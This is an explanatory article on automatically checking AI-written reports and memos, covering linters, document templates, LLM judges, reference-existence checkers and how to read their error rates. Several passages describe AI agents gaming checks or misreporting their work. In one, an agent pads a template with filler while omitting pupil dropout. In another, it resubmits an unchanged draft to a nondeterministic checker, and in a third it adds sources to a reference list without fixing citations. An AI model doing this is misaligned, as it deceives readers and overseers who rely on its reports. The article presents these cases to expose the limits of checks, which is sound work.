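# Automated checking of AI-written reports, summaries and memos

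## What checking means for code and for prose

Automated checking uses programs to look for errors in the reports, summaries and memos that language models write, before anyone relies on them. Some of these programs are short scripts that check that a required heading is present. Others use a second language model to compare each sentence with its source. Both kinds are *checkers*, and a *flag* is a checker's report that something in the document may be wrong.

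Automated checking of AI-written prose is modeled on the checking of software. In 1978 Stephen Johnson of Bell Labs released lint, a program that finds suspicious constructions in other programs. Programmers now run its descendants and several stronger tools on AI-written code, but no comparable routine exists for prose. When an AI agent writes a data analysis and a memo about the results in the same session, the analysis has to run before it produces anything, but the memo can go to its reader without being checked.

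That contrast is more about which checks are available than which ones people use. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code to see that it finished without errors, 19.4% mentioned reading it, and only 2.8% mentioned a test suite. People may leave out steps they took, so the true figures could be higher. Still, plenty of AI-written code evidently gets only a light check, even though stricter ones are available.

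### Three documents with false references

In October 2025 the accounting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero traced the report's 45 citations in its June 2026 investigation, *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Five pointed accurately to a real source. The other 40 were faulty, but that does not mean 40 sources do not exist, because 28 of those citations led to a real source under an altered title, author or date. The remaining 12 were too vague to match with anything.

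GPTZero's staff also compared the 33 traceable sources with the passages that cited them. Twelve sources supported the passage, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the passage, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. Checking that a reference is correct is evidently separate from checking that it supports the claim, and a tool that does one cannot replace a tool that does the other. In one case, the KPMG report credited a Japanese railway with AI agents that predict disruptions, but the best match for the citation was a 2019 press release with no mention of AI.

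GPTZero sells the checker it used, which gives it a reason to find errors. But it published a verdict for each citation, usually with a likely source. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, the Financial Times verified the findings. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that it is unconfirmed how much of the report an AI system wrote.

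In July 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the country's employment department a review of the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The review cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as the news site Region reported. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used generative AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the job. They used it to shorten an existing summary of a court case, and to complete and format the citations from the full source list they had given it. People then reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

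Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to Finance Department testimony in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The corrected version of the review also needed correcting. A further version replaced it in February 2026, according to a notice on the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

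South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy over fabricated sources on 26 April 2026, sixteen days after its publication for comment. At least six of the draft's 67 sources were fabricated, according to a civil rights group's letter reported by iAfrica. In a statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification.

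### Linters, type checkers and tests

A linter scans the text of a program, without running it, for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. For example, it flags the line `y = 2` in a function that never uses `y` again. Astral's *unused-variable (F841)*, the documentation for this rule in a Python linter, describes such a variable only as "likely a mistake". The programmer may have left it there on purpose, and can rename it to stop the flag. A clean result means only that the linter found none of its listed patterns, so the program may still not do its job.

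A type checker examines what kind of value each part of a program handles, such as a number, a piece of text or a list. The documentation of mypy, a type checker for Python, gives the example of a program that asks for the user's favourite number and then computes `number + 1`. Python receives the answer as text, even if the user types "7", and cannot add 1 to text. mypy reports the error before anyone runs the program. It guarantees more than a linter does, because it rules out such mismatches wherever the code declares types, but the guarantee doesn't cover parts that programmers leave undeclared. mypy also accepts a program that adds 1 where it should add 2, because both are numbers.

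Catching that last mistake takes a test, which runs the code and compares the result with an answer that somebody wrote down beforehand. *Get Started*, the introduction to the Python testing tool pytest, gives the example `assert func(3) == 5`, where `func` adds 1 to its input. The function returns 4, so the test fails. The failure doesn't show whether the function or the expected answer is wrong. Software engineers call the source of the expected answer the *oracle*, and finding a trustworthy one can be harder than writing the test.

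A passing test guarantees the stated result only for the input tested. Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* (1969) that tests can reveal bugs but never prove that none are left. He also pointed out that if a program has N components, each correct with probability p, the whole program works with probability at most p to the power N. By the same arithmetic, a report with 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, has only about a 37% chance of containing no error.

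Proof is the only check on code that covers every input. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a pipeline for security software in which an AI agent writes the code but does not judge it. A prover first tries to establish that the code meets its specification for all inputs. The pipeline then runs tests with known answers, tests the code against independent implementations, and checks that its running time does not leak secrets, because each of these can catch faults that the proof does not cover. The proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong in the same way as the 5 in the test.

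### What prose lacks

These checks depend on four properties of code. It has a formal grammar, so a program can split any line into its parts without guessing. Its values can have declared types, it does something when a computer runs it, and someone can state in advance what it should do.

English prose has none of these in the form a checker needs, but people can supply some of them. Grammar is the easiest to supply. An organisation can impose a template with fixed headings and a fixed reference format, and a program can then check the document's form much as a linter checks code. Writers can give figures something like declared types by recording what each one measures, in which group, and its *provenance*, meaning the file or calculation it came from. Although a program can't run a sentence, it can often run the calculation behind it, and it can look up a reference in a catalogue.

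Prose is harder than code to check against an expected result. A summary can be checked against its source document, but a report on an open question usually has no known answer to check against, since the client commissioned the report to get one. The client can write down beforehand what the report must cover, and a checker can use that list to find omissions, but the list can't show whether the report's main conclusion is true.

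*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks checks on a ladder of eight rungs. A check's place depends on whether passing it guarantees that the claim is true, and on how hard it is for the system being checked to pass without being right. Formal proof is at the top, with executable tests just below. Comparison with cited sources is fourth, expert human judgment sixth, and a model's own opinion last. Most of the research agents in the survey rely on checks from the fourth rung down. The ranking measures how far one can trust a verdict, not how much the check can examine, so an executable test ranks above expert judgment even though it can't help decide whether a conclusion goes too far.

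One way to check prose more rigorously is to translate it into formal statements. A proof checker can then confirm that a statement follows from its premises, but Ding and colleagues point out that it cannot determine whether the statement means what the original sentence meant. The same problem arises, less visibly, whenever a checker turns a sentence into a database query or a yes-or-no question.

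The bottom rung, the LLM judge, still matters because it can be applied to any sentence. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to give a verdict on a text. For example, it might be given a passage from a source and a sentence from a memo, and asked whether someone who had read only the passage would accept the sentence. It needs no template or declared types, but its verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct, and it can err systematically, for instance by favouring its own writing.

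### Faithfulness and factuality

A source *supports* a claim if someone who read only that source would accept the claim. The claim may still be false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates support from truth in machine-written summaries. A text is *faithful* if it agrees with the sources its writer worked from, even if those sources are wrong, and *factual* if it agrees with the world, on the best evidence available.

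Suppose a museum leaflet gives 1968 as the year of the first Moon landing. A summary that repeats 1968 is faithful to the leaflet but false. If the summary instead gives the correct year, 1969, it is unfaithful, and a checker that has only the leaflet should flag it.

Maynez and colleagues had people read summaries from several neural systems, and the readers found substantial amounts of invented content in the output of every one. The researchers also compared automatic measures with the readers' judgments. Measures of *entailment* (whether one text follows from another) tracked faithfulness better than the standard scores did. That result favours checkers that test whether a sentence follows from its source over cruder ones that count shared words.

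An *unsupported claim* is one that the evidence consulted does not establish. It may well be true, so an editor who deletes every unsupported sentence will lose some true ones. Nor can the editor trust every supported sentence, because the sources may be wrong.

### How to count a checker's errors

Checkers make mistakes too, and the figures that describe those mistakes are easy to misread. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 references, of which 50 are *fabricated references* (citations to works that do not exist). The counts in this table are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

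| | Flagged | Passed | "Cannot tell" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Real references | 38 | 874 | 38 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 880 | 42 | 1,000 |

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 items, 50 of which are errors, and flags 40 of the errors and 38 of the correct items. The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. *Precision* is the share of its positive verdicts that are right. If the positive verdict is a flag, precision is 40 of 78, or 51%, so someone reviewing the flags would find that about half of them are wrong.

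Some checkers certify items as sound instead of flagging bad ones, so their positive verdict is a pass. In this example, 874 of 880 passes are right, which is 99%. That is less impressive than it sounds because the *base rate*, meaning how common the error is among the items, is only 5%. A program that passed every reference without checking any would be right 95% of the time.

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate of errors. On a list like KPMG's, where 40 of 45 citations had something wrong with them, a checker with the same detection and false-positive rates would almost never raise a false alarm. A Lancet study described by Raconteur found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers. If the same checker gave one verdict per paper, it would flag about 440 papers in 10,000, and about 400 of those would contain no fabricated references. A vendor's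 precision figure therefore means little without the base rate in the material it was measured on.

"Cannot tell" is an *abstention*, neither a pass nor a flag. GPTZero abstained on the 12 untraceable KPMG citations. Abstaining is often the honest course, but it can also make a checker look better than it is. The table's detection rate counts the four fabricated references that received a "cannot tell" as missed. Excluding them would raise the rate from 80% to 87%.

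### An invented memo

The memo below is invented, and so are the trial and the research it cites. In the example, an AI agent has analyzed a trial of an AI tutor in schools and written a memo about the results. It had the trial's data files and a template to follow.

| Part of the memo | What the agent wrote | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 240 pupils enrolled, 150 with the tutor and 80 without | 150 and 80 make 230 |
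| References | An entry for a paper on tutoring | The paper does not exist |
| Earlier research | "It doubled homework completion, and the gain lasted two years", with a citation | The study is real, but the researchers followed pupils for two months |
| Main result | An effect of 0.31 | The figure is in the agent's files, where it belongs to another subgroup |
| Background | "Most districts now use such tutors" | The sentence has no citation |
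| Conclusion | "AI tutors therefore raise attainment" | The results come from one grade |
| Pupils who left | Nothing | 30% of the pupils left the trial |
| Limitations | No such section | The template requires one |

A careful reader with only the memo could catch the faulty arithmetic, notice the missing citation and perhaps object to the conclusion. They would need the agent's files to discover the wrong subgroup and the departed pupils. The claim about two years may be the most deceptive of these problems, because anyone who looks up the study will find that it exists.

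## Form and structure: linters and document templates

The missing Limitations section is the easiest of the memo's faults to catch because it is a fault of *form*, which a program can check without understanding the text or knowing whether its statements are true. For example, a program can check whether the required headings are there or whether any sentence runs past 40 words. Adding up the memo's enrolment figures is a different kind of check because it compares what two statements claim.

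Linters flag things that should not be in a text. Template checks look for required parts, and a pass certifies only that those parts are present.

### From pattern to message

proselint is a free linter for English prose that turns advice from usage guides into patterns. Pacer and Suchow (2016), in *Linting science prose and the science of prose linting*, explain how they built it, using the word "decimate" as an example. It once meant killing one in ten and now usually means destroying a large part, so some readers will object whichever sense the writer intends. The rule consists of a pattern, `decimat(?:e|es|ed|ing)?`, which matches the forms of the word, and a message advising the writer to find another. Given "The storm decimated the crop", proselint prints the file name, the line and column where "decimated" starts, the name of the rule and the message. Some flags also name an authority.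 The one for "very unique" credits David Foster Wallace, according to proselint's project page.

Pacer and Suchow add a rule to proselint only if a recognized expert has stated it clearly, and they leave it out if experts disagree. They also leave out grammar, because a program often can't detect a grammatical error without knowing what the writer meant. "Man bites dog" may be a correct headline, or the writer may have swapped the nouns. Even simple rules can depend on context. For example, proselint flags the apostrophe in "the 50's", but "50's manager" is correct in an article about the rapper 50 Cent, so its designers wrote a detector that turns the rule off there.

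They take this trouble to avoid false alarms. A writer has to consider every flag, so a linter that is often wrong can cost more time than it saves. Pacer and Suchow score linters with a formula:

lintscore = T × (1 − α)^k, where α = F / (T + F)

T is the number of correct flags and F the number of false ones, so 1 − α is the linter's precision. The constant k, which is at least 1, sets how heavily false alarms count. With k = 2, a linter that raises 10 correct flags and 1 false one scores 8.3, while one that raises 20 correct flags and 40 false ones scores only 2.2, although it finds twice as many errors. The formula does not penalize missed errors.

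Pacer and Suchow measured those two ratios of false to correct flags for proselint and Microsoft Word. The comparison is ten years old, and it may overstate proselint's accuracy, because the tool's designers used essays from well-edited magazines both to measure its false alarms and to find new rules that caused them.

Users of Vale, a linter that first appeared in 2017, choose which rules it applies. They include documentation teams at AWS, Microsoft and GitLab, according to Vale's press page. Each rule sets the type of check, the parts of the document to check, the message to show and, if there is one right answer, how to fix the problem, according to Vale's *Styles* page. One example on that page is a rule against ending a heading with punctuation, which uses the pattern `[a-z][.?!]$` to match a lowercase letter followed by a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark at the end.

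Vale first identifies the headings, sentences, links and code in the file, then searches only the headings for that pattern. It would flag "What we found." but not "Results for grade 5.", because the character before the second heading's full stop is a digit. This mistake is easy to diagnose by reading the pattern. Only two of Vale's twelve kinds of check match patterns. Others count words, check spelling or measure reading difficulty, and none of them uses a language model.

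Each rule also has a level: suggestion, warning or error. Only errors make a run fail. The software company GitLab uses the levels to limit noise, according to its *Vale documentation tests* page. An error blocks a change to its documentation, a warning appears beside the change, and a suggestion appears only in the writer's own editor. Staff must fix every existing violation of a rule before they can add it at error level. GitLab also discourages rules that authors would often have good reason to ignore.

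### Templates as declared types

The nearest equivalent in prose to a declared type is a document type, which lists the parts a document must have. The note *Automated tests for text* proposes document types for a collection of notes. A specification would need a design section, for instance, and an argued claim would need sections for evidence and reasoning. The note recommends adding a requirement only after a document has gone wrong for lack of it. Its author had not built any of this, but developers of research agents have built systems with similar requirements. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that must end their work with a report containing set sections, including evidence, limitations and references.

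A schema for the invented memo could look like this:

```yaml
type: research_memo
sections:
  Question:    {min_words: 15}
  Evidence:    {min_words: 40}
  Method:      {min_words: 40}
  Results:     {min_words: 40, each_figure_needs: source_file}
  Limitations: {min_words: 40}
references:
  each_citation_needs: matching_entry
```

The program collects the memo's headings and compares them with the list. If the memo has the first four sections, the result is a single message:

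```
memo.md: error: research_memo requires a section "Limitations"; none found
```

The schema does not catch the other faults. The nonexistent paper on tutoring passes because it has an entry in the reference list, which is all the schema requires. The effect of 0.31 passes if the agent names the file it came from, even though the figure belongs to another subgroup. The agent can also satisfy the schema by adding 40 words about the need for further research, without mentioning that 30% of the pupils left the trial. Detecting that omission requires a rubric for content.

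Stricter schemas make it harder to fill in a template without giving real content. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025), an AI agent must state before it starts a task which files and measurements will prove that it succeeded. A program rejects the statement if it lists no files, includes a measurement with no declared type, or has a placeholder instead of a run identifier. *ResearchLoop* (2026) applies types to individual claims, using a ledger that gives each claim in a paper an identifier, a class such as "design" or "effectiveness", and a status showing whether the evidence for it has been admitted. A program can confirm that the status is filled in, but someone still has to decide whether it is correct.

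When a document fails a check, the program can send it back with a list of what is missing. *Skill-Contracted Agents for Evidence-Aware Materials Literature Analysis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this into an agent that writes reports on materials science papers. A program checks that each draft has the required fields and a note on how far the evidence reaches, and that it has no empty text or duplicated boilerplate. If any check fails, the agent rewrites the faulty fields and keeps the rest.

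In *MIRA*, Wu, Tuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a gate on a *deep research agent*, an AI system that searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. A detailed report had to be 5,000 to 10,000 characters long, include at least ten images that the agent had inspected, and cite at least eight pages that it had opened. The program used the agent's log to check that the agent had inspected the images and opened the pages, so this gate checks a little more than form. On 32 requests, the agent produced no compliant reports without the gate and 25 with it. The gate added about 20 model calls per request to the 43.5 made without it. Scores on a benchmark of report quality also rose, from 43.2 to 47.7, perhaps because the agent opened more sources.

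### Rules that a language model applies

A program that searches for the heading "Limitations" will reject a memo whose author called the section "What we could not test". The schema's author can add alternative headings one by one, or ask a language model whether the memo has a section on its limitations under any heading.

*Linting Style and Substance in READMEs* (Mynampaty, Josephine and colleagues, 2026) presents LintMe, a linter for READMEs, the files that introduce software projects to their users. It combines programmed checks with checks by a language model. Each rule is a short chain of operations. The rule that limits emoji, for instance, extracts them from the text, counts them, and compares the counts with limits for the whole document, each paragraph and each line. Another operation sends the document and a rule written in plain English to a language model, which must answer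 PASS, or FAIL with the affected lines, the problem and a suggested fix.

A dozen of the tool's roughly 50 rules rely on a model. They check, for example, whether the README explains its jargon, keeps a neutral tone and gives instructions that its intended readers will understand, which no list of patterns could do. The researchers also tried the tool on recipes, with a rule that ingredients should have generic names. Enforcing that with patterns would require listing every ingredient and brand.

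Eleven people, mostly graduate students, tried LintMe on their own READMEs. They could adapt the rules, though several found the tool took some learning. One participant asked for a rule that would score how helpful a README was to other users. The first version was too vague to be useful, so the participant had to tell the model to base the score on which sections were complete.

The researchers also compared LintMe with plain requests to four language models, using five well-known READMEs. LintMe flagged an average of 25.4 issues per README. The models flagged 9.6 when asked for any improvements, and 7.25 when given LintMe's list of rules. Nobody established how many of these flags were correct. Mynampaty and colleagues point out that many of the rules have no agreed right answer, since people differ, for example, on what counts as a neutral tone. By proselint's standard, a linter that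 raises more flags is better only if most of them are right, so the study doesn't show that LintMe is more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that its model-based rules will sometimes flag good text and pass bad text, but they give no rate for either. The required answer format also doesn't let the model abstain, and they suggest adding an "unsure" verdict.

### What a model's judgment loses

The first loss is repeatability. A pattern always produces the same verdict on the same text, but a model may not. Mynampaty and colleagues reduced the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero where they could. LintMe's prompt for automatic fixes includes an instruction to behave like a deterministic function. Neither measure guarantees identical verdicts. If a template check depends on such a model, an agent might get a rejected draft accepted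 by resubmitting it unchanged.

Repeatable checks are especially useful when an AI system repairs its own text. In *Introducing Voices* (2026), Joseph Kato, who maintains Vale, describes asking a Claude model to explain how computers find websites using only the 850 words of Basic English. The first draft broke the rule 25 times, although the word list was in the prompt. Successive repairs cut the violations to 2, 1, 1 and then 0, but also introduced forbidden words that had not been in the draft. Vale caught these because it applied the same list each time.

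A model's verdict also lacks an identifiable cause. When a pattern produces a flag, the matched words are the cause, and removing them removes the flag. A model can name the lines at fault, but that is part of its answer and may not reflect what led to the verdict. In the LintMe study, one participant found that a fixed rule was flagging Python code because its settings allowed only Bash, and added Python to the list. Another noticed that the rule against hateful language, which uses a model, flagged "master" and "slave" separately but missed "master-slave". The participant suspected the hyphen and changed the counting steps, which had no effect, then reworded a prompt, which fixed the problem but didn't show what had caused it.

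Fixed rules and models also miss different things. Kato had Vale and a language model each review the same draft once. The model found every forbidden phrase that Vale found, but missed two overlong sentences. It also found nine problems that no pattern could detect, such as the vagueness of "several caching solutions". This is only one draft, but it suggests using fixed rules for counting and a model for problems that nobody can write a pattern for. Some of a model's findings can later become patterns. On another of Kato's sample drafts, five of the eleven flags Vale now raises come from rules he wrote after a model had spotted the problem.

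### A false paragraph in perfect form

The following paragraph is invented, as is its source.

> Water boils at 60 °C at sea level (Harlow, 2019). We confirmed this with 40 thermometers in Lisbon, the capital of Spain. The boiling point rises with altitude and reaches 80 °C at the summit of Everest. One limitation is that Lisbon lies 3,000 metres above sea level.

Every sentence in the paragraph is false, yet it has evidence, a method, a result and a limitation. Its sentences are short, its temperatures have units, and its citation would match an entry in a reference list. A model applying LintMe's rules on tone and clarity would have no grounds to fail it either. The model could probably give the correct boiling point of water at sea level, 100 °C, but those rules don't cover factual accuracy.

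Kato shows an agent's draft of a software announcement in which Vale flagged four phrases, including "excited to share". The agent removed all four. The version that passed still contained the claim that the software starts "roughly 40% faster", a figure that no rule had checked.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often models produce output with the right format but the wrong content. They asked 21 models to extract facts from documents and transcripts into records with named fields and declared types. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. Its records fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right. Part of that gap is wording, because the strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American". Other errors were factual, as when one model described a person as an "American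 country music artist" although the source supported only "country music artist". That record still passed the schema check because the field accepted any text.

A check of form can prompt a new error. Wu and colleagues asked their agent for a short report on why Roman concrete lasts so long in seawater. Their automated check rejected the first draft because it could not reach three of the cited pages. The agent opened three new pages and put them in the reference list, but did not change the text or the citation numbers. The check accepted the revised report, even though a sentence about crystals growing in the concrete now cited the wrong page and a clause about seawater corroding steel cited a page that did not mention it.

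## Whether the cited works exist

The tutoring paper cited in the memo passed the template check because the reference list had an entry for it. A reference checker searches databases of published work for the paper itself. It confirms that the work exists if it finds a matching record and flags the reference otherwise.

### When a search finds nothing

A search for a fabricated reference should find nothing, but a search for a real work can also fail, for at least three reasons.

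The citation may give the wrong title, author or date, as 28 of KPMG's 45 citations did. People made such mistakes long before language models. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) cites earlier studies in which 25% to 54% of references had at least one error. A checker that treated every wrong detail as a fabrication would therefore accuse many honest authors.

A link may also be dead because the page has moved or disappeared since the writer cited it. An archived copy, if there is one, shows that the page existed. Or the work may be *unindexed*, meaning the databases the checker searches have no record of it. Scholarly databases leave out most press releases and many government reports, so this problem is worse for a business report like KPMG's than for a scientific paper.

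*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* audits five language models' answers to questions about orthodontics and sorts their citations into three groups. A citation is verified if a database returned a record, non-retrievable if every search finished without finding one, and not assessed if a request failed before the database returned a result. Only a non-retrievable result is evidence of fabrication, and it is not proof.

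### Checking the memo's reference

Suppose the memo's entry looks like this. The entry is invented, and so are the records that the checker finds.

> Hartwell, J. and Osei, M. (2023). AI tutors and reading progress in primary schools. *Journal of Tutoring Research*, 14(2), 88–104.

The entry ends with a DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article.

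The checker first parses the entry, splitting it into authors, year, title, journal and DOI. This is easy here but harder in a PDF, where a reference may run across two columns. If the checker cuts the title in the wrong place, it will search for a title that doesn't exist. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker on the website AtomGPT that uses a language model for this step. The model doesn't always split a reference the same way, so an entry can get different verdicts on different runs.

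Next the checker looks up the DOI. Suppose it belongs to an article on soil chemistry. If the checker only confirmed that the DOI was registered, it would pass the memo's entry. Comparing the titles reveals the mismatch, but the writer might have pasted the wrong DOI, so the checker then searches for the title.

No single database covers everything. Abbonato's tool, CheckIfExist, first searches Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and retrieves up to three possible matches. If the best one is a poor match or any field differs, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two larger catalogues of research. Suppose the closest record in all three is "AI tutors and reading progress in secondary schools", which has different authors and a different journal from the citation.

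The checker then compares the fields. CheckIfExist scores titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and dividing by the length of the longer title:

similarity = 1 − (changes / length of longer title)

Turning "primary" into "secondary" takes six changes. The longer title has 44 letters without its spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 6/44, or 86%. None of the authors' surnames match, which gives 0%, and suppose the journal names are 40% similar. The AtomGPT checker combines such scores with fixed weights:

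score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

For the memo's entry, that is 51.6 + 0 + 6, or 57.6 out of 100.

Finally, AtomGPT labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60, so it would only just flag the memo's entry. But its formula has a gap, because it substitutes the title score when an entry lists no authors or journal. If the agent had left out both, the entry would have scored 86 and passed.

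The "partial" label works as an abstention. A checker should also abstain when a database doesn't respond. AtomGPT's checker instead gives the reference a score of zero if Semantic Scholar is too busy to return any candidates, so it flags the reference for an unrelated reason. Someone should follow up every flag. For the memo, they could open volume 14 of the journal and check pages 88 to 104.

Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had found in papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". The authors' names revealed most of the fabrications. The titles often looked real, and those of the 28 partial matches were on average 94% similar to the title of an existing paper. Since every reference in the test was fabricated, the test doesn't measure how often the checker flags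 real ones.

### How often checkers flag real references

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark that measures both kinds of mistake. Of its 2,526 references, 1,036 are real, and nearly all of those are to papers from machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 contain errors of 14 types, grouped by how much work a person would need to find them. A DOI that doesn't exist takes one lookup to find. Real authors attached to an invented title take some cross-checking, and a title that differs from the real one by a word or two takes more. The researchers made most of the incorrect references by altering real ones or prompting a language model, but 108 came from published papers.

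The study tested thirteen checkers on 1,119 of the references. One only looked up DOIs, and the others were language models that judged each reference from memory. The share of real references wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% for the DOI lookup to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The DOI lookup wrongly flagged few references because it flagged few overall, and it caught only 22% of the bad ones.

Changing the prompt's wording shifted a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. The rate can also change even when the prompt stays the same. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

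Most of the models were more likely to flag real papers as fake when the papers were recent and could not have been in their training data. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% on the main test to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. This is a serious weakness in a checker for reports on current topics, which often cite new papers.

In a test by Kim and colleagues, letting models search databases increased false positives. The models could make up to five lookups per reference. GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose more, from 13% without tools to 43% with them.

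The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, but every database lacks some real papers. If three databases each lack 10% of real papers, independently of one another, at least one will lack a given real paper 27% of the time, but all three will lack it only 0.1% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend flagging a reference only when every database lacks it or a record contradicts it. If a single database has no record, the checker should abstain and pass the reference to a person.

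Their two-stage cascade comes close to this policy. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater first labels each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. A language model with database access then checks only the uncertain ones and settles about half of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage and all references still unsettled counted as flagged, the cascade caught 99.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones.

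Those figures are probably too good, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and its checks partly mirror the benchmark's error types. For that reason, they left the program out of their rankings and call its results an upper bound. On a held-out set of references from the same period, the cascade's false-positive rate was 5.8%. Nobody has yet tested the design with a first stage built by someone else.

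The ranking also depends on what counts as a fabrication. Four of the 14 error types involve a real work cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. If flagging those counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone does better than the cascade. Kim and colleagues point out that conferences haven't agreed on a definition, so two checkers can classify the same reference differently even when they find the same facts.

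### What a flag is worth

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly all the references are real. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references at a conference. Among the language models that worked from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-positive rate, 0.050, and a detection rate of 0.476. Out of 10,000 references, it would do the following:

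- 200 references are fabricated, and it flags 0.476 × 200 = 95 of them.
- 9,800 references are real, and it flags 0.050 × 9,800 = 490 of them.
- Of its 585 flags, 95 are right, which is 16%.

Someone would have to look into about six flags to find one fabricated reference, and 105 others would go unnoticed.

In terms of odds, the same calculation starts at 2 to 98 that a reference is fabricated. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.476 / 0.050, or about 9.5, which raises them to roughly 1 to 5. For a flag to be at least as likely right as wrong, the detection rate would have to be at least 49 times the false-positive rate, so even a checker that caught every fabrication could wrongly flag no more than about 2% of real references.

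The table applies this calculation to several of the checkers in HALLMARK.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right, if 2% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
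| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater (upper bound) | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Cascade with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (upper bound) | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

A checker with a low percentage in the last column can still be useful. Someone checking a memo with 40 references could expect about six false alarms from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Sonnet catches nearly twice as many fabrications, which is well worth six lookups. A conference with hundreds of thousands of references may not have the staff to look up every false alarm, and each one puts a named author under suspicion.

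### Five tools on three documents

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 bad ones, including some with wrong titles, authors or DOIs and some to works they could not trace.

| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
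|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it also flagged half of the good ones. About 47% of its flags were right, a share that high only because bad references were so common in these documents. If 2% of references were bad, about 4% of its flags would be right at the same error rates. HalRef was right in 31% of its flags, slightly worse than a program that flagged every reference, which would have been right 32% of the time.

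The test is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document, so the tools could easily rank differently on other material. The false alarms are harder to dismiss, since every tool flagged at least 20 good references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to errors in reading references from PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on how many searches the databases allow. Better software could fix some of these problems, but the gaps in the databases would remain.

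General chatbots can do some of this checking too. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) planted ten nonexistent works among 100 citations from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all ten, and Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine. Ali and Elawady don't report how many real citations the chatbots flagged, so it's unclear whether an examiner would save any time.

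Fabricated references may be easier to prevent than to detect. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that research tools almost never produce them if they retrieve real papers and use code to verify each citation. The remaining errors are mostly citations of real papers that don't support the claim and small mistakes copied from the database.

### Two audits of the published literature

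Two large studies from 2026 counted fabricated references in published research, and they dealt with false alarms in very different ways.

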